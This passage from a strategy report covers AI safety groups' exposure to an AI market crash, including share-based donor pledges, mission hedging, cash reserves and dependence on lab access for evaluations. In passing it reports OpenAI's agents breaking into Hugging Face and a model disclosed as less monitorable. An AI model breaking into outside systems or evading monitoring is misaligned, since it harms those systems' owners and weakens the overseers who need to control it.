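The next wave of money is even more closely tied to one share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company matches at up to three to one. The fund, pledges and match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and $144 billion a few days later at $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes their total value by about $1.6 billion.

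The third source is Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued this pledge at $79 billion in late October, using the price from the last private funding round. Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic states in its filing that the pledges are voluntary and revocable.

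Little of this money can reach a safety group soon. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Until then they carry the full risk of a crash, since agreements of this kind usually forbid hedging too. Much of the money may also go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example of what the fund might address. It also rules out using its shares for lobbying or political giving, so a group that campaigns for legislation should leave the fund out of its budget.

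TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood Research, one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, depends on philanthropy, and that its largest known grant came from Coefficient. If AI shares fell, the budget for such investigations would shrink, and TNW expects the need for them to grow at the same time. That would be true if AI progress continued after a crash and struggling labs cut their own testing, but if progress stalled, the need would fall along with the funding.

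### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has lost a major funder before. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, with AI safety among its main causes. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

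Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other work because they expected money that never came. Those who had been paid might have to give the money back, because the bankrupt company could try to recover it for its customers. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, announced that it would return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist projects, eventually paid back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

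Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast emergency grants. Neither could replace a donor that had planned to give so much. Open Philanthropy was also raising its standards for new grants, partly because Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022.

Good Ventures doubled its payouts to $344 million in the year to June 2022, although its assets shrank by 9%, and paid out $338 million the next year. Moskovitz and Tuna helped by adding $1.9 billion to the foundation that year. The payout figures cover every cause, so AI safety funding could still have been cut, but they show that a rich foundation can keep giving through a bad market if it chooses to.

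An AI crash would probably be more like Meta's fall than FTX's, with many donors losing part of their wealth and few losing everything overnight. But they would all lose money at the same time, so fewer funders would be able to rescue another funder's grantees.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, the director of an animal welfare charity, as saying that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They have only partly applied this lesson in AI safety, judging by Coefficient's share of the 2025 total. Having several funders also helps less if they all hold the same stocks.

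### The argument for mission hedging

Some donors deliberately keep their AI shares, although the obvious advice is to sell them. This is a form of *mission hedging*, which means holding investments that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse. For instance, if smoking increases, a charity that fights lung cancer needs more money, and any tobacco shares it holds are likely to be worth more. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran named the idea and built the first formal model of it.

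In the model that Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, sets out, a foundation first invests its endowment *a*₀. A shock then changes both the amount of harmful activity and the returns on its investments, and the foundation spends everything it has left on reducing the harm. Let *M* be the good that one more dollar would do at that point, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the returns on two assets. Moving a little money from asset 2 to asset 1 changes the expected result in proportion to

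*a*₀ E[*M*] E[*r*₁ − *r*₂] + *a*₀ Cov(*M*, *r*₁ − *r*₂).

The first term is a higher expected return, the usual reason to prefer an asset. The second is the covariance between an asset's extra return and the value of a dollar. It is positive if asset 1 does best when money is most useful, so a foundation may gain from holding that asset even if its expected return is no higher. A mission hedger therefore wants some of the company-specific risk that ordinary investors diversify away, as long as that risk moves with the harm.

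Suppose a donor has $100 million, and that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A diversified portfolio will be worth $100 million either way. An AI portfolio will be worth $160 million if progress is fast and $40 million if it is slow, so both portfolios have the same expected value. Assume the good done equals the square root of the money (in millions) times the level of danger, which is 3 with fast progress and 1 with slow.

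The diversified portfolio then does 30 units of good in the fast case and 10 in the slow one, an average of 20. The AI portfolio does about 37.9 and 6.3, an average of 22.1, which is 11% more. If the danger were 2 in both cases, the diversified portfolio would still average 20, but the AI portfolio would average only 19 because the donor would be taking on risk without any benefit in return.

The model also requires that a dollar does more good when the danger is greater. Roth Tran's example is an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit, so it helps more people when there are more smokers. AI safety may not work like that. If progress is very fast, a donor who has suddenly become much richer may find nobody left to hire and no time to train anyone.

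### When prices fall and the danger doesn't

The hedge fails if the market crashes while AI progress continues. For example, donors could lose half their money because lenders became afraid to lend or interest rates rose, while AI systems kept getting more dangerous.

To include this case, suppose the AI portfolio still has an even chance of rising to $160 million or falling to $40 million, but the danger stays at 3 in a share *q* of the falls. The AI portfolio then averages 19 + 3.2(1 + 2*q*) units of good, and the diversified one averages 15 + 5(1 + 2*q*), so the diversified portfolio is better once *q* is above about 58%. If AI keeps improving in three quarters of investment crashes, as estimated earlier for planning, the AI portfolio does about 2% worse. A slightly higher expected return on AI shares would reverse this small difference, but mission hedging still looks much less attractive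 than it does when prices and danger always move together.

The cause of the fall matters too. On 5 November 2026, investors sold partly because they expected limits on data centres. If such limits slow AI progress, a mission hedger loses money when it is needed less, which is how mission hedging is meant to work. But a donor who funds a campaign to limit data centres also loses money if the campaign succeeds.

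This conflict of interest is the main objection to holding AI shares. A donor with billions in Anthropic has a reason to oppose a pause or keep delaying the sale. Keeping the shares in a foundation prevents personal enrichment, but donors also like to have more to give away. Critics compare it to climate donors owning oil companies. Roth Tran's *Mission insurance* (American Economic Association, 2019) offers a modest reply to worries of this kind, calling mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and leaving room for others to divest. The article adds that there is little evidence that one foundation's trades in existing shares affect a company's finances. That defence does not cover early investments in Anthropic, because that money went to the company itself.

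Suspicion of a donor can damage the groups it funds even when the donor behaves well. In a September 2026 post on X, Bass (2026), a critic of the safety movement, alleged that Good Ventures held more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and concluded that METR, which relies on some of the same donors, was on Anthropic's payroll. The figure is unconfirmed, and a funder owning shares in a lab is different from the lab paying its evaluator. But METR cannot easily answer the charge while the holder of the couple's stake is secret. Evaluators have the most to lose and should ask their donors to disclose AI holdings, or look for other donors.

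### What selling could cost

People who defend holding AI shares answer that a donor who sells could miss out on most of the money they would otherwise have had. Suppose AI companies grow from 5% of the stock market to 50% because AI transforms the economy. AI shares would then have done ten times as well as the market as a whole. Other companies' share of the market would have fallen from 95% to 50%, so their shares would have done about half as well as the market. A donor who held the whole market would end up with a tenth of what AI shares would have brought, and one who avoided AI companies would end up with about a twentieth.

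The arithmetic is right, but the 5% is out of date. Nvidia alone made up more than 5% of the S&P 500 in October 2026. If AI companies started at 30% and rose to 60%, a donor who held the whole market would miss half the gain, and one who avoided AI would miss about 70%. Those losses are still large, but they matter less to someone who thinks such a boom would end in disaster within months, because the money would come too late to spend on safety.

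A donor can protect near-term grants by selling only some of their AI shares. One with $1 billion in AI shares who gives away $50 million a year could move $100 million into short-term government bonds. That would cover two years of grants in any market and keep 90% of the hedge. Options can also limit losses, but bonds are better for grants already promised. At a volatility of 60% and an interest rate of 5%, the right to sell in a year's time at 70% of today's price costs about 7% of the shares' value, so insuring all the shares every year would be expensive.

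### How large a reserve a group needs

A group that receives grants cannot control what its donors own, but it can estimate how much income it would lose if their wealth fell. Suppose it raises and spends $4 million a year, including $2.8 million (70%) from donors who hold much of their wealth in AI shares. If each 1% fall in those donors' assets cuts their giving by 0.8%, a 50% fall cuts it by 40%. The group then loses $1.12 million a year, or 28% of its income. If the trough lasts two years, it needs $2.24 million to cover the gap, which is nearly seven months of spending.

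Each of these assumptions could be wrong. Good Ventures' record in 2022 suggests that less than 80% of a fall might pass through. But if a single donor supplies $2 million of the $2.8 million and stops completely, as FTX did, the group needs $4 million for the same two years. A group should calculate both figures, because an average across donors hides the effect of losing the largest one. The group's other donors would also cut back in an economy-wide crash. If they gave 20% less, the two-year gap would grow by $480,000.

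The table shows how three other measures would shrink the $2.24 million.

| Measure | Reserve still needed | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors pay half of the exposed grants two years in advance | $1.12 million | Donors lose the chance to change their minds | The crash comes late in the two years |
| Exposed share of income falls from 70% to 50% | $1.60 million | Years of fundraising outside technology | New donors want different work |
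| Spending falls by 10% after the first six months | $1.64 million | Fewer staff when labs may be cutting their own | Managers delay the decision |

With all three in place, the group would need only about $200,000. Advance payment helps the most, provided the donor hands over the full amount at the start. A three-year grant paid in yearly instalments still leaves the group short if the donor can't pay the later ones, as FTX's grantees found. If a donor pays in shares, the group should sell them as soon as they arrive.

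Donors outside technology take the longest to find. A family foundation whose wealth is in farmland will probably be more interested at first in how AI affects children, jobs or fraud than in loss of control. Some safety groups could honestly offer work on those topics, but it would distract others from the problem they exist to solve. An alignment laboratory, for example, would do better to rely on advance payment and a larger reserve.

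Planning cuts in advance costs a group nothing until it makes them. The director should decide in a good year which projects would end first and which early sign of falling income would trigger the cuts. For a group that spends $4 million a year, a 10% cut that starts after six months saves $600,000 over two years, while one that starts after a year saves $400,000. The group should protect work that a crash would make more useful, such as the campaign for a bill on bankrupt labs' models. A funder could set aside money for that campaign now and agree to release it when large cloud companies cut their spending, so that nobody has to ask for it while markets are falling.

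A group that saves a tenth of its $4 million budget each year needs more than five and a half years to build the $2.24 million cash reserve, and a crash may well come before then. It should therefore ask for the reserve as a separate, one-off grant that is not tied to a particular project, and keep the money in insured deposits or short-term government bonds. Some funders will object that a group with savings needs their money less. If Anthropic's shares hold their value, the best time to persuade them will probably be spring 2027, when thousands of employees can start to give their shares away.

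## Building relationships beyond the AI labs

A safety group with plenty of savings may still be unable to work if the labs stop cooperating. Evaluators need access to models that the public cannot use, and many other groups get staff, free computing power or political support from the same few companies. These benefits last only as long as managers at the labs keep approving them.

### What the labs provide

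Access matters most to evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The developers also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. In October, Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising METR's staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

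Free computing is easier to overlook. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a large number of free tokens, the units labs charge for when they sell access to their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has disclosed that several labs also give it free access for research unrelated to specific evaluations. Suppose an evaluator tests each model on 200 long tasks, runs each task ten times and would otherwise pay $40 a run. Free tokens would save it $80,000 per model, or $480,000 a year if it tested six models annually.

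Labs also employ many alignment researchers and sometimes support safety laws, as Anthropic did with California's SB 53 in 2025. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies behind the voluntary White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The companies can still back out, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

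| Benefit | The lab cuts costs | Another company buys the lab | The lab goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Fewer staff to host evaluators, so narrower tests | The new owner may stop or renegotiate it | Ends unless the trustee or a buyer continues it |
| Jobs for safety researchers | Posts that earn no revenue are at risk | Some researchers move to product work | All end, though rivals hire some of the staff |
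| Free computing | Easy to withdraw, especially if compute is scarce | Depends on the buyer's policy | Ends, because creditors want paying customers |
| Voluntary commitments | Remain in force with fewer people to carry them out | Lapse unless the buyer adopts them | Lapse |
| Political support | Lobbyists turn to subsidies and lower costs | Follows the buyer's interests | Ends, though former executives may still speak out |

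### Safety staff under commercial pressure

Technology companies cut several teams of this kind in 2022 and 2023. Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Two months later Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, laid off about half its staff, including most of a team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft closed the team during layoffs in early 2023, although it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

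Microsoft was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the time and wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. So managers can cut a safety team in a boom as well as in a slump, if they think it delays products. None of these teams worked on preventing catastrophes, so they are only a rough guide to what a frontier lab would cut.

OpenAI provides closer evidence. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a new Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders left. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework to say it might relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In September 2026, weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that the model was "less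 monitorable". In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accuses the company of putting performance and profit first with the model, though this is a critic's reading of OpenAI's motives.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

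Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI has not described the information, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

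Under either account, the dismissals hurt the evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for both outside groups that investigated the break-in, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The same article describes outside evaluators apparently getting less access than OpenAI had promised. In September, Sam Altman had offered them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to expand the arrangement.

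Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. All of this happened while OpenAI could still raise money. A lab in financial trouble would have stronger reasons to narrow access and could cite its budget as the justification.

### Who gains leverage in a bust

A lab that runs short of money has to satisfy the people who can fund it and the people who can shut it down. Most safety groups know these people less well than they know the labs.

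| Who | What they could require of an AI developer | What a safety group can offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich technology companies | Safety tests and a security review before a purchase | An independent review of the lab's models and unfinished safety work |
| Cloud providers | Protection of model weights and checks on users' identities | Signs of misuse to watch for, and help with emergency drills |
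| Creditors | Loan conditions on security and incident reports | An estimate of how a theft or accident would reduce the value of their collateral |
| Insurers | Specific tests and controls before they provide cover | Test results and records of past incidents |
| Courts | Secure storage and sale of a bankrupt lab's models | Independent expert witnesses |
| Governments | Outside testing in return for contracts, loans or permits | Draft conditions and technical advice |
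| State attorneys general | Compliance with consumer law, charity law and earlier agreements | Technical evidence and introductions to former employees |
| Labour and consumer groups | Protection for staff who report dangers, and redress for customers | Plain explanations of technical risks |

Technology companies with large profits from other businesses would probably gain the most from an AI crash. Commenters on Remmelt Ellen's post about such a crash thought Microsoft could rescue or absorb OpenAI and Amazon could rescue Anthropic. A buyer decides in the first few weeks which teams to keep, so a safety group would need to know the buyer's security staff before the sale.

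Cloud providers can insist on security checks after a crash caused by limits on construction, because computing capacity will be scarce. After a crash caused by weak demand, they may accept almost any customer.

Creditors can demand new terms once a lab breaches a loan agreement. Their aims may conflict with safety, though, because the quickest way to recover a loan may be to release an untested model. A safety group could still persuade them to protect the model's weights, since a stolen model is worth less as collateral. Insurers have less leverage. Many don't want to insure AI labs, and since January 2026 they have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. They can impose conditions only if a law, a lender or a large customer makes the lab buy cover.

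State attorneys general have already influenced how an AI lab is governed. In 2025, former OpenAI employees and independent experts wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit business, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. The attorneys general eventually let a revised plan go ahead with conditions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign behind the letter, these include giving only the nonprofit the power to appoint OpenAI's directors, requiring the business to consider only its mission in safety and security decisions, and letting a committee of the nonprofit require the business to reduce risks.

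In a bust, these conditions could conflict with lenders' claims for repayment, and it is unclear how a court would decide. But bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its safety and consumer protection laws. An attorney general could therefore keep enforcing those laws against a bankrupt lab while most private lawsuits against it are on hold.

Unions and consumer groups would gain influence from public anger over lost jobs and savings. Lab staff would probably lose influence, and fewer of them might sign a public statement like the one on pacing in July 2026 if they expected layoffs soon.

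### Inside influence and outside movements

People in AI safety disagree about how much effort should go into the labs. In the post on an AI crash, Remmelt Ellen argues that influence from inside is already failing. Ellen cites the end of the Superalignment team, Anthropic's release of AI agents, and the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. A crash would also weaken advisers who gained their positions by warning about powerful AI.

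Ellen thinks lasting reform needs agreement among civic groups that often oppose each other, and possibly civil disobedience. Few people in AI safety have organised anything like this, so Ellen wants funders to pay experienced outsiders to build the movement. Artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, some Christians and families harmed by deepfakes already object to AI.

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, September 2025) argues that such a movement would do more harm than good. Members join for a simple demand, but the policies that would reduce AI risk keep changing. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been stuck with an obsolete demand by 2025. Nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk the way road safety campaigners can count deaths to see whether a law works. Leicht therefore expects people with simpler complaints about technology companies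 to take over the movement.

Leicht also worries about appearances. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because they believed public opposition to the ban was genuine. If safety funders had paid to organise that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial. Protesters' mistakes might also discredit researchers who share their funders. Leicht would prefer separate groups that each represent a real constituency, such as workers, artists or young people. The model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child abuse.

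Other writers think the field needs a broader base of supporters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that building one may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a coalition with unions, churches and similar groups based on a shared fear of concentrated power.

Knight Lee, a commenter on Ellen's post, agrees that safety advocates should befriend these communities but would also keep working with the labs. If a lab goes bankrupt, its researchers will find jobs elsewhere and take their influence with them.

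In a continued boom, work inside the labs is most useful. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led to calls for new regulation. Ellen's claim that the inside approach is failing is therefore too strong when applied to evaluators, though it describes the labs' voluntary promises fairly well.

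It may also be too late to decide whether a popular movement should exist. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In the data centre votes of November 2026, voters were mainly worried about local effects, which suggests that Leicht was right about where popular energy would go.

A crash with continued progress is the best case for a movement. Many people would be angry, the labs would be weak, and AI systems would still be getting more dangerous. But organisers would need to have started years earlier, and much of the anger would go into demands for jobs and compensation. Lee's argument only partly holds here. Researchers who move to a cloud company keep their knowledge, but their new employer decides whether anyone has to listen to them. They might have more influence at an evaluator or a government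 testing institute, if either could afford to hire them.

In a crash where AI progress also stalled, a campaign against superintelligence would struggle to keep its members, and former lab researchers might leave the field. Groups with narrower aims would probably last longer, because criminals would still use existing models to commit fraud and employers would still use them to cut jobs. Partnerships with these groups are the most robust of the three options. Access to the labs is suited more to a boom, and a mass movement is suited specifically to a crash in which AI keeps improving.

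Ellen and Leicht are closer than they first appear, since both want people with their own constituencies to do the organising. They differ mainly on whether those people should form a single movement. A funder could support several existing groups without asking them to adopt demands about superintelligence, and could publish every grant. Publishing grants would not prevent accusations of artificial support, but a secret grant that came out later would look much worse.

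### Mapping the dependencies

An organisation can start by listing everything it gets from each lab. For each item, it should record who at the lab approves it, when the agreement ends, and how long the work could continue without it. A small group can do this in an afternoon.

The list will often show that a whole project depends on one person. An evaluator that regularly talks to only one employee at a lab should ask for a second contact, preferably in another department, such as legal or security. The evaluator should also keep its own copies of test results whenever the agreement allows it.

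Working with several labs helps less than it seems to, because a crash would affect all of them. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a crash, and that each of three labs would end its cooperation with a probability of 60% in a crash and 10% otherwise. Each lab then has a 22.5% chance of withdrawing. If the withdrawals were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.225³, or about 1%. The actual figure is

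0.25 × 0.6³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.5%,

nearly five times as high. A fourth lab would reduce this risk, but a source of work that doesn't depend on labs at all, such as a government contract, would do more. METR has a small one with the European AI Office.

A lab can also make one of its assessors dependent by buying it. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but a weaker company might accept such an offer in a slump.

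### Putting access into contracts and law

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that a lab can expel an evaluator, while a bank cannot expel its government supervisors. Gyges also criticises METR's small staff, free tokens and friendships with lab employees. METR discloses many of these ties itself, and none of them proves that its findings are biased. The objection about expulsion is harder to answer, since it would apply even to an evaluator with no ties to the lab.

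A contract can solve part of the problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits on their work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal.

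An evaluator that is worried about a crash should ask for several more terms:

- The lab gives 90 days' notice before it ends access, and lets the evaluator finish tests already under way.
- The lab provides a year's computing credits at the start.
- Any company that buys the lab takes over the agreement.
- The right to publish continues after the agreement ends.

Even a good contract gives an evaluator limited protection if the lab goes bankrupt. American law lets the trustee reject a contract that neither side has finished carrying out, which leaves the evaluator with a claim for money that it may never collect. In a 2019 trademark case, the Supreme Court ruled that rejecting a contract does not cancel rights the other party has already received. So the evaluator would probably keep a right to publish earlier findings, but it would lose future access to the models.

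Only a law can make access compulsory for every lab and every later owner. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the September accord left oversight to the companies, and Senator Blumenthal wants independent audits to be mandatory. A bill should specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and who pays. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on it over five years, but either could easily spend less in a bad year. A levy that labs pay in advance to a public body would be safer.

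The labs are choosing auditors in December 2026, so this is a good time for evaluators to negotiate. They will find it much harder to add terms after they sign, or after a lab starts cutting costs.

### Choosing new partners

Two or three new relationships are enough for most groups. An evaluator might choose a cloud provider's security team, an insurer and the technology staff of a state attorney general. An advocacy group might choose a union, a church network and a law firm that handles bankruptcies. If each relationship takes one day of staff time a week, three will take 60% of a full-time post.

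A small joint project, such as a training session on AI-assisted fraud, shows whether the relationship is useful more quickly than a series of introductions does. If the partner hasn't asked for help or offered any after six months, the group should try someone else.

A group that takes on new partners can lose its access to the labs. A lab may hesitate to show unreleased models to an evaluator that also advises an attorney general who is investigating it. The evaluator could limit its advice to general methods and published results, and leave campaigns to other organisations. An advocacy group that has never had access can be much bolder.

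Partners will also have their own aims. A union may support a safety bill only if it also protects jobs, and a cloud provider may favour security rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The two sides should write down which measures they will support together and which each is free to oppose. If a partner offers to help with a law on incident reports only in exchange for support for an unrelated ban, the safety group can decline the deal and keep the relationship.

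Partisan labels are harder to avoid. Most state attorneys general are elected as members of a party, and American unions mostly support Democrats. A group whose only new allies are a union and a Democratic attorney general will have trouble getting a meeting with Republican senators. It could add a Republican attorney general or a conservative family organisation, since Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn both opposed the ban on state AI laws. That may upset existing supporters, so the director should explain the choice to them before they read about it in the press.
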